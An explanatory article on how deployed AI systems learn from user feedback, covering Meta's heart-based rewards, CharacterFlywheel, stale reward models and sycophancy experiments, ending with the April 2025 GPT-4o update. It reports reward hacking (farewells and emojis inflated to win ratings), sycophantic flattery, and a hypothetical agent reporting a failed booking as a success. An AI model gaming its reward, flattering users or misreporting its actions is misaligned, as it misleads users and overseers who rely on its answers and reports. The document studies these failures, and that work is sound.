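# Where the safety reward comes from when a deployed AI system learns from its own use

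## How a deployed system comes to grade itself

Online adaptation means repeatedly updating an AI system on data from its own deployment. A company releases a chat assistant or a coding agent, records how people use it and react to its answers, and trains the next version partly on that record. The older method, which is still common, is to improve a model only between releases, using material the developer collects beforehand, such as answers from paid annotators, comparisons between pairs of answers, and simulated tasks with checkable results.

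A deployed system that learns from its own use needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and it produces too many for staff to read. It is fairly easy to tell whether a user liked an answer, since users react, but much harder to find out whether the answer did any damage.

A hypothetical company runs a chat assistant that holds a million conversations a day and gets a new version every night. Users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down or send a complaint, an automated grader scores the conversations, and a small team reads a sample. In 100 of the million conversations, the assistant gives a harmful answer. For example, a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can use ibuprofen for her back. The assistant tells her that a week of it will be fine, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she presses thumbs-up. A man asks for help finding out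 which town his former partner moved to in order to get away from him, and he presses thumbs-up when the assistant works it out.

### One turn of the loop

On a given day, the company serves a checkpoint, which is one saved copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves). The company logs the user's question, the model's answer, any button the user pressed, and what the user typed next. A signal is anything in that log that the company treats as evidence of how good or safe an answer was.

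Before training, someone has to decide how to turn the log into a reward, a number for each output that training pushes the model to increase. A thumbs-up might count as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, but that leaves unrated conversations without a reward. One common answer is a reward model, a second model that predicts the rating from the text and so can score any output. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at Meta in three steps: choose a user signal, train a reward model to predict it, and use the predictions as a reward. The signal was the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, and the reward model estimates the probability that a reply will get one.

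The next step is to update the model. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(*y*|*x*) to each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) states the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected reward. When each complete answer gets a single score *R*(*x*, *y*), this is the policy whose answers have the highest average score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process as rating responses, then making the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Qualities that the reward leaves out do not affect the update, but developers often add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which preserves some of those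 qualities.

A company that trains the next version of its model to imitate the answers users kept is doing reinforcement learning, even if it never writes down a reward. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, moves the weights in the direction *r* · ∇log π(*y*|*x*), averaged over outputs, where *r* is the reward and the gradient ∇ points towards weights that make the answer *y* to prompt *x* more probable. If *r* is 1 for every answer that users kept and 0 for the rest, the discarded answers contribute nothing, and the remaining direction is exactly the one that imitation training takes. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They warn that users' choices about which answers to keep act as a reward function that nobody designed, and that it may conflict with the developer's safety training.

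Timing matters because each rating applies to an answer from a particular version of the system. On-policy data come from the version now in training. If the data come from an older version, the ratings may concern answers that the current one would hardly ever give. A developer can correct for the mismatch by weighting each old answer by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, but those ratios become erratic as the versions diverge. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, can ship a new checkpoint every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that this speed matters partly because stale data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

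Before the new checkpoint is deployed, it has to pass a release gate, a set of tests that can block its release. OpenAI says its tests include fixed test sets, hands-on trials by its own experts, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and a comparison on a small number of live users. A gate stops a problem only if the tests check for it and the company acts on the results. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users had gone through all of these tests. If the checkpoint passes, the company deploys it and the cycle repeats.

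### What the update changes

Retraining the main model's weights has the broadest effect. It can change answers on every subject, including those nobody gave feedback on, which makes it appealing but is also why it needs a gate.

A company can instead leave the assistant unchanged and adapt a safety filter that runs beside it. The filter, often called a guardrail, is a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and decides whether to let them through. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the filter's weights fixed too and gives it a memory of written rules. Users occasionally report that the filter blocked something harmless or allowed something it shouldn't have. Between periods of service, the system turns those reports into general rules, and writes narrower rules where similar cases got opposite verdicts.

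Reports are few and some are wrong, so a general rule needs supporting evidence before it has much influence. The system counts the cases that support the rule, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*, and treats the rule's unknown reliability as a Beta(1+*s*, 1+*c*) distribution. It scores the rule by a low quantile of that distribution, so a rule with little evidence scores low even if no case has contradicted it. At the 5% quantile, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions scores about 0.22, and a rule with twenty supporting cases and no contradictions scores about 0.87.

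Filters can also learn through changes to their weights. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter at the security company Sangfor. People confirm each new kind of failure in live traffic, language models write training examples of it, and the retrained filter goes back into service. In the invented company, a better filter could stop the answer about ibuprofen but could not supply the right one.

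The third thing that can change is the stored notes of an agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of agents that improve by storing and reusing experience while the model's parameters stay the same. After each task, the system distils what happened, and the feedback on it, into a short note. When a new task *x* arrives, the system fetches the relevant notes *M*(*x*) and places them next to the task, so the model's output comes from π([*x*; *M*(*x*)]) instead of π(*x*). A release gate that tests the model without its notes would miss this kind of change, because the model file is unchanged.

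Notes that a system keeps as text can later be trained into its weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model extracts lessons from its records of use. It is then trained to answer without the lessons the way a copy of it answers with the lessons in view.

### Who does the grading

Deployed systems grade themselves to different degrees. At one extreme, the grade comes entirely from outside, as when a doctor finds internal bleeding, a court finds negligence, or a program fails to run. The company may choose whether to count such a result, but it did not produce the result. User ratings and complaints also come from outside, though the assistant's manner can influence them.

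A further step toward self-grading is a judge that the company builds, either a reward model or a language model with the company's rules in its prompt. It is cheap enough to run on all million conversations. But its rules, and probably many of its blind spots, come from the company whose product it grades, and it may well belong to the same model family as the assistant.

When a model scores its own work, Pan and colleagues call this self-reward and distinguish it from rewards that come from fixed rules or a separate reward model. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) instead classes the model's own confidence and self-evaluation as internal rewards, and the environment, explicit rules and majority voting as external ones. Majority voting seems out of place among the external rewards if the votes are several answers from one model, because they then measure the model's consistency, and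 a model can be consistently wrong about a drug such as warfarin.

A deployed system can grade itself even without a reward. In the method Dong and colleagues call reward-free, nobody assigns a score, but by default the deployed model itself draws the lessons from its own record. The Sangfor system only partly grades itself, since people confirm that a threat is real and the deployed filter then measures which training examples are difficult.

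### Satisfaction and safety

What a grade measures is a separate question from who gives it. A satisfaction signal is evidence about whether users got what they wanted, whereas a safety signal is evidence about whether the output harmed anyone or put anyone at risk. The conversations about warfarin and the former partner both score well on satisfaction and badly on safety.

Developers distinguish safety from user satisfaction. OpenAI's list of things its rewards should cover has separate entries for "are they safe" and "do users like them". At Meta, Han and colleagues trained three reward models, one each for hearts, helpfulness and safety. The hearts came from live traffic, while the safety model learned from pairs of answers to deliberately hostile prompts, which expert annotators had marked for violations. Every training run gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight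 on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the run. The part of the reward that came from users therefore measured satisfaction, though Han and colleagues call the heart only a proxy for it, and the safety part came from work the company had commissioned. It would be wrong to say that such a system "learns safety from its users", and anyone writing about one should specify whether a signal measures satisfaction or safety.

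Harm is rare, which is one reason not to learn safety from live use as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indications of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are messages to which a bad answer could do serious damage, and the bad answers themselves should be rarer still.

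The user often can't see the harm either. The woman with the bad back asked because she didn't know, so she can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. The man's former partner never sees the conversation and can't rate it. If the bleeding starts ten days later, the assistant that gave the answer has since been replaced by ten new versions.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gathered such complaints from practitioners and the research literature. The true labels needed to check a deployed system are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and some harms are spread across thousands of people and can't be observed in any one of them. Participants in NIST's workshops also brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful. Because logs contain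 plenty of satisfaction data, a reward based on the most plentiful data will reward satisfaction unless someone adds a safety term from another source.

### Counting rare harms

Three quantities describe how an automated grader copes with rare harm. Prevalence is the share of all traffic in which the harm occurs, here 0.01%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes. Give the invented company a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and one day looks like this:

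| Conversations in one day | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The grader catches nine in ten harmful conversations, but fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations it flags are harmful. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With a stricter threshold, the grader would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful conversations.

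False flags also distort what a system learns. If each flag lowers the reward, 99% of the penalties fall on harmless conversations, and training steers the assistant away from whatever triggers the false flags, which might be any talk of medicines. The daily total of flags is also a poor way to detect a harmful update. Suppose that tonight's update doubles the number of harmful conversations to 200. The total rises by only 89, from 10,089 to 10,178, while the number of false flags varies by about 100 from one day to the next by chance alone.

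### Four questions for any signal

The signal may cover only a small share of the traffic. Suppose users of the invented assistant rate one conversation in a hundred. That gives 10,000 ratings a day, but if harmful conversations are rated as often as the others, only about one of the day's 100 harmful conversations will have a rating. The people who respond are also not a fair sample. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected users to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy.

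Any safety signal can be judged by how well it tracks harm, whether it comes from a grader, a button or a complaint form. For a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts, sensitivity and specificity measure this. Some signals reward harmful answers. The two thumbs-ups in the invented case are worse than no feedback, because training on them makes such answers more likely.

The delay before a complaint arrives can be measured in versions as well as in days. If a system gets a new checkpoint every night, a complaint that comes in after a month concerns a model thirty versions old. Staff can still use the complaint to decide what to test for, but it is badly off-policy as a reward.

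Users can manipulate the score by organising to vote an answer up or down, and employees can do so by moving a threshold before a launch. Training can also distort the score without anyone intending it. If some feature of an answer raises the score without making the answer better, training will tend to reinforce that feature, which is known as reward hacking. The practitioners at the NIST workshops identified the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

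A signal can do well on one question and fail another. A coroner's finding tracks harm closely and few people can tamper with it, but it covers almost none of the traffic and may come a year late. The thumbs-up button is quick and any user can press it, but the warfarin answer got a thumbs-up.

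## Ratings and reactions from users

Most chat products let users react to an answer with one tap on a thumb, star or emoji. The reaction usually arrives within minutes, while that version of the model is still in service, and it costs the company almost nothing to collect. Turning reactions into a reward takes several steps, and Han and colleagues describe how Meta carried out each one.

### From a heart to a reward

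Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Of the signals the team considered, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down, hearts best predicted whether new users came back. New users who hearted a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Meta therefore chose hearts for their link to retention, which has no obvious connection with safety.

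The team then built a training set of a million examples. Each contains a reply, up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. At the live rate, only about 1,000 of the million would be hearts, and a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. The team raised the share of hearts to 10%, which inflates the classifier's predicted probabilities. If the other examples are a random sample of ordinary traffic, the odds of a heart in the training set are about 111 times the live odds, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a live probability of about 0.9%. The ranking of replies, which training mostly depends on, stays the same.

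The classifier is a small language model from Meta's Llama family, with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single score. On 5,000 later conversations it had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time.

Each label comes from a different conversation, but the reward has to rank several answers to the same prompt. To test how much this matters, the team took a public dataset of paired answers and removed one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the rest was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs. However, every answer in that dataset had a label, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of users choosing which answers to rate.

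In the last step, the assistant writes four answers to each prompt, and training moves it towards the one a reward model scores highest, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Meta ran three such tasks at once, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and at most 0.3 for heart reactions.

Each task had its own prompts, and the safety model scored only answers to hostile ones. It learned from expert annotators, not from users. A question like the one about warfarin and ibuprofen isn't hostile, so the heart model or the helpfulness model would probably score the answer instead of the safety model.

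### More hearts, at a price

Han and colleagues first checked whether the heart model could forecast what users would do. They had it score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. The correlation was strong, at 0.95, but Meta had not trained any of those versions directly for hearts, so none had been pushed to exploit the heart model's mistakes.

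The team then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
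| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% increase means about 97 extra, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages of this score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores matter. The helpfulness model follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that annotators prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))), where *r* is the score. A drop of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 implies about 52%.

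The paper's introduction reports the gain in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous given these numbers. The rise in safety violations is small and doesn't grow with the weight on hearts, so some of it may be noise. But the team also found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated in general. One reason is that people seldom heart a refusal, so the heart model gives low scores to refusals even when refusing is right. If the assistant had declined to find the town where the man's former partner now lives, he probably wouldn't have sent it a heart. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward to limit violations.

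The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style, and the live results fit that view. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The most visible side effect was that the assistant, with the larger weight on hearts, overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and closed conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, the assistant answered each time with another warm goodbye. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as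 the original.

### Who rates, when, and what silence means

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, and they come from a selection effect. A user has to do two things to leave a heart: bother to react at all, and choose the heart. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*,

P(heart | *x*, *y*) = P(reacts | *x*, *y*) × P(chooses heart | reacts, *x*, *y*).

The first factor depends on the answer as well as the prompt, so it can differ among the four candidate answers and affect which one wins. For example, a farewell brings the conversation to the point where people tend to react, so it can raise the score even if nobody likes the answer any better.

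Few users give ratings or reactions in any of the products with published figures. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations had at least one rating. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers having little reason to interrupt their work to press a button.

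Written reactions are scarce as well. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which just under 4% contained any feedback, some of it as terse as "wrong". The paper's own interviews with 16 regular users of chat assistants pointed to four barriers to good feedback, including one it calls verifiability. The woman who asked about ibuprofen would have faced that barrier, because she had no easy way to check the answer.

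Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) caution in *Who's in Charge?* that users choose whether to rate Claude's answers, and that the rated conversations probably over-represent very good and very bad ones. The mix of raters can also change over time. In a year of rated conversations, the share that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions rose, but the team couldn't tell whether the assistant's behaviour had changed or different people had started rating.

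A missing reaction is even harder to interpret, because the user may have got the right answer and moved on, or may have given up. Meta's training set labels both cases 0, so the classifier learns partly what makes an answer good and partly what makes people click the heart.

A company can't tell from its ratings alone how many of the users who give no rating are satisfied. Suppose that a share *q* of users are satisfied, that satisfied users give a thumbs-up at rate *r*₊, and that dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down at rate *r*₋. The company sees thumbs-up in a share *q* · *r*₊ of conversations and thumbs-down in a share (1 − *q*) · *r*₋. These two observed shares aren't enough to determine the three unknowns *q*, *r*₊ and *r*₋.

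In the invented company, users rate 10,000 of the day's million conversations. Say that 4,000 of the ratings are thumbs-up and 6,000 are thumbs-down. Two very different products could produce that log:

| | Satisfied users | Share of satisfied who rate | Share of dissatisfied who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mediocre assistant | 400,000 | 1% | 1% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
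| Good assistant, vocal critics | 800,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 4,000 | 6,000 |

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured how far off a simple average of ratings can be. They took thousands of answers that GPT-4 had already scored for quality, counted 62.5% of them as good, and simulated users who rated only some of them. When dissatisfied users were up to 10 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, 26% of the ratings were positive, an error of 36 points. The error grew to 43 points when they were up to 30 times as likely, and was 2.5 points when both groups rated equally often. The simulation is better evidence than the figures they cite for a real product, 34% positive feedback against an estimated true quality of 83%, which come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.

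They propose using outside knowledge of how people use the buttons, such as a rough assumption that unhappy users are two or three times as likely to rate. This raised the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repeat simulations, but it is too wide to tell from it whether an overnight update made the product slightly worse.

Even a perfect correction would only recover average satisfaction. The simulated users rated answers correctly whenever they rated one, but the woman with the bad back rated hers incorrectly, and her thumbs-up would count as a success. If satisfied users rate less often, the correction would give her rating extra weight to represent the many satisfied users who didn't rate.

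Sparse ratings are also easy to manipulate. At Meta's rate, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts, so a few hundred coordinated accounts leaving several hearts each could double the total. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that feedback is honest and leave organised manipulation as an open problem.

### Why CharacterFlywheel stopped short of training on ratings

Another group at Meta tried several user signals and decided not to train on them directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after it.

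The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth in week-long live tests. Breadth is the average share of days, or other time units, in the test period on which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The best results for a single version were gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Neither measure can distinguish users who keep returning to a character because they enjoy it from those who are unable to stop.

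The team trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, leave a thumbs-up, leave a thumbs-down, or write a comment. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up, which they used as extra scores for ranking candidate answers when assembling training data. They dropped the heart, which Han and colleagues had chosen as their main signal. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these signals unsafe to optimise directly.

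The first is delay. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and save the thumbs-up for the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on these ratings favours long answers over questions. That could be dangerous in a medical conversation. If the woman with back pain had not mentioned warfarin, the best reply would have been to ask what other medicines she takes.

A second bias arises because users tend to press thumbs-up as they finish a conversation, when the replies are full of thanks and good wishes. A reward model can learn to reward the pleasantries themselves. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery problem that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

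The share of positive ratings also differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings were positive in role-play and 60% in image generation, a reward model could predict ratings fairly well from the type of use, without evaluating the answer.

A user's mood from earlier turns also affects ratings. A thumbs-up from a user who was already delighted three messages earlier is weak evidence about the quality of the latest reply, but the reward models relied too heavily on signs of the earlier mood. Conversation history can also affect the policy directly. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the reward model's input so that it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the assistant was copying the style of the earlier turns.

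For the main reward, the team used comparisons by trained annotators, who saw two replies to the same conversation and chose the more engaging one. The reward therefore didn't depend on which users chose to rate replies, but it still measured how engaging a reply was. Safety again came from outside the reward. Automatic classifiers screened the characters, the users' prompts and the replies, people reviewed uncertain cases, and each new version had to pass automated safety tests and deliberate attacks by testers. The team also filtered live conversations for safety before training on them, so the conversations most likely to teach the model about harm were also the most likely to be left out.

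### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12, one of the eight versions released after launch, was a clear failure. It left breadth almost unchanged, at +0.05%, and reduced depth by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

The reward models had predicted a very different result. Before each release, the team calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's answer above the old one's. The win rate on user traffic was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12, it was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testing, where the old version's answers usually scored higher.

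Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to training that pushed the model too hard towards high scores on user traffic, until it gave kinds of answers that the reward model could no longer score reliably. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 did well with users, so emojis alone can't explain the failure, but the team took their overuse as a sign of trouble and changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data to reduce it.

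After version 12, the team decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, with a target of 60%. It also treats a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning. The win rate comes from the same kind of model that supplies the reward, so a very high one may only show that the assistant has learned to score well with that kind of model. Versions 13 to 15 stayed under the cap, and engagement rose again.

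The exact limit of 65% rests on only one failure and a handful of successes. It applies to Meta's reward models, data and product, so another company would have to find its own limit by comparing win rates with live results. The gap between the two win rates is probably the more useful warning for others, since it can show that a model has improved only on the kind of traffic used to train its reward model.

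Nie and colleagues also cited the version 12 failure as one reason for keeping user signals out of direct training. Noisy ratings can't fully explain the failure, though, because the main reward came from annotators' comparisons, which a model can also overfit.

### Reward models go out of date

Another weakness of the annotators' comparisons was that reward models trained on them soon stopped working on new conversations. The team collected comparisons in batches and retrained the reward model after each one, so they could test every reward model on batches from before and after its training data. The table gives the results for interactive data, in which annotators chatted with a character and judged its replies as they went. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model chose the same reply as the annotator, and guessing would score 50%.

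| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 Sept 2024 batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 Sept 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 Oct | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 Nov | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 Dec | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model agreed with annotators on 60.8% of pairs from its own batch but only 50.3% of pairs from the batch dated 25 days later, which is about chance. Every reward model in the table scored between 50% and 55% on batches newer than its training data. When annotators judged finished conversations instead of chatting themselves, the September model's accuracy stayed further above chance, falling from 72.5% on its own batch to between 56% and 58% on later ones.

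Some of the low accuracy is due to disagreement among annotators. In a separate experiment, reward models matched the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, and scored about 71% on pairs where three annotators had agreed. Disagreement can't explain the sudden drop on new batches, because the October model scored 64.4% on the same October pairs where the September model's accuracy had dropped. Nie and colleagues suggest that the conversations had changed.

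Retraining on the new batch restored the accuracy and lowered it only slightly on older batches, so a company can manage the problem if it keeps paying annotators. If it instead builds a reward model once and uses it for months, it may be training its assistant on rewards that are close to noise.

Training prompts also become outdated. The team trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on the recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

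## When harmful answers get good ratings

Even if every user gave a sincere rating, some harmful answers would still score well, as the one about ibuprofen did.

### Why people approve of harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons why feedback can reward harm. One is that people like to hear that they are right. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or endorse their actions when candour would serve them better. A man who describes a quarrel with his sister would probably rather hear that he handled it well than that he owes her an apology.

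People also rate an answer before its consequences arrive, as the woman with back pain did.

In other cases the user can't see what the system did. An agent that books flights might report success after the booking tool returned an error, and the traveller would have no reason to doubt it until check-in.

The last reason is malice. The man who wanted to find his former partner got what he asked for, and his thumbs-up accurately reflected that. Some users may also rate strategically, to teach a model behaviour that its developer doesn't want.

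Each problem would need a different remedy. Asking for the rating a week later might help with delayed harm, and showing users a log of the agent's actions might reveal a failed booking. Neither would change the rating of a user who wanted the harm. A later rating may not help much with flattery either, if the user still believes what the assistant said.

### How people rate flattery in experiments

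Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured what people thought of sycophantic answers and how the answers affected them. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or sided with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an assistant set up to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

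The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Written scenario | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. An expanded version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in which a single interaction was enough to reduce willingness to make amends. The experiments measured intentions and didn't track whether participants apologised.

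When people can compare assistants, a smaller majority prefers the flattering one. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. At least some of them therefore seem to have distinguished between pleasant and useful, which a thumbs-up button doesn't let them record.

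More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no added instructions and with instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. All four versions did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default version with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

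Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk to one of the four versions about topics such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, the accurate version got 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default got 4.41 and 4.26. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default. One likely reason is that the default was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of test questions.

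A reward based on ratings like these would favour the default over the more accurate version, but it would give the system little reason to adopt extreme flattery. The experiment doesn't show whether people disliked being contradicted or the way it was done, because the instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree. If tone was the cause, a developer could recover much of the lost approval by making a frank assistant warmer, but if people dislike disagreement itself, gaining approval will always mean losing some accuracy. The experiment also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one.

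Some reward models have the same bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests public reward models on prompts that contain a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Training on such a reward would push the assistant towards confirming the user's mistake on those prompts.

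### When approval outweighs safety

A company that wants both safety and approval can add the two scores together. Suppose it scores each answer from 0 to 1 on both, and sets the reward to

*R* = safety + *w* × approval,

where *w* is the weight on approval. The man who quarrelled with his sister could get a flattering answer, with a safety score of 0.6 and an approval score of 0.8, or a frank one, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5. All of these scores are invented.

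| Weight on approval | Reward for flattering answer | Reward for frank answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The flattering answer is 0.1 worse on safety and 0.3 better on approval, so it scores higher overall when 0.3*w* > 0.1, or when *w* is above one third. At that threshold, safety still has three times the weight of approval. Raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 would make training on this pair favor the flattering answer instead of the safer one.

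In general, the less safe answer wins when *w* exceeds the safety gap divided by the approval gap. If the flattering answer were 0.5 worse on safety, *w* would have to be above 1.67. A safety score therefore protects well only against answers that it penalises heavily. If it doesn't penalise the harm at all, as might happen with the answer about ibuprofen, the harmful answer wins with any positive weight on approval.

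The flattering answer can also come to score higher without any change to the weight on approval. If the company halves the weight on safety, perhaps to make room for other goals, the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one sixth.

Nie and colleagues watch for a related problem at Meta by comparing how often stylistic features, such as emojis or stock phrases, appear in high-scoring and low-scoring answers. A company could track agreement with the user in the same way, and might then notice before release that its reward had begun to favour flattery.

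### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added an approval reward to a model that hundreds of millions of people used, and the model became more sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstruct the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company.

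That month's update made several changes at once to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI gives no weights, but its account includes both changes that favour the flattering answer in the invented example: a new reward for approval and less influence for the reward that had opposed it.

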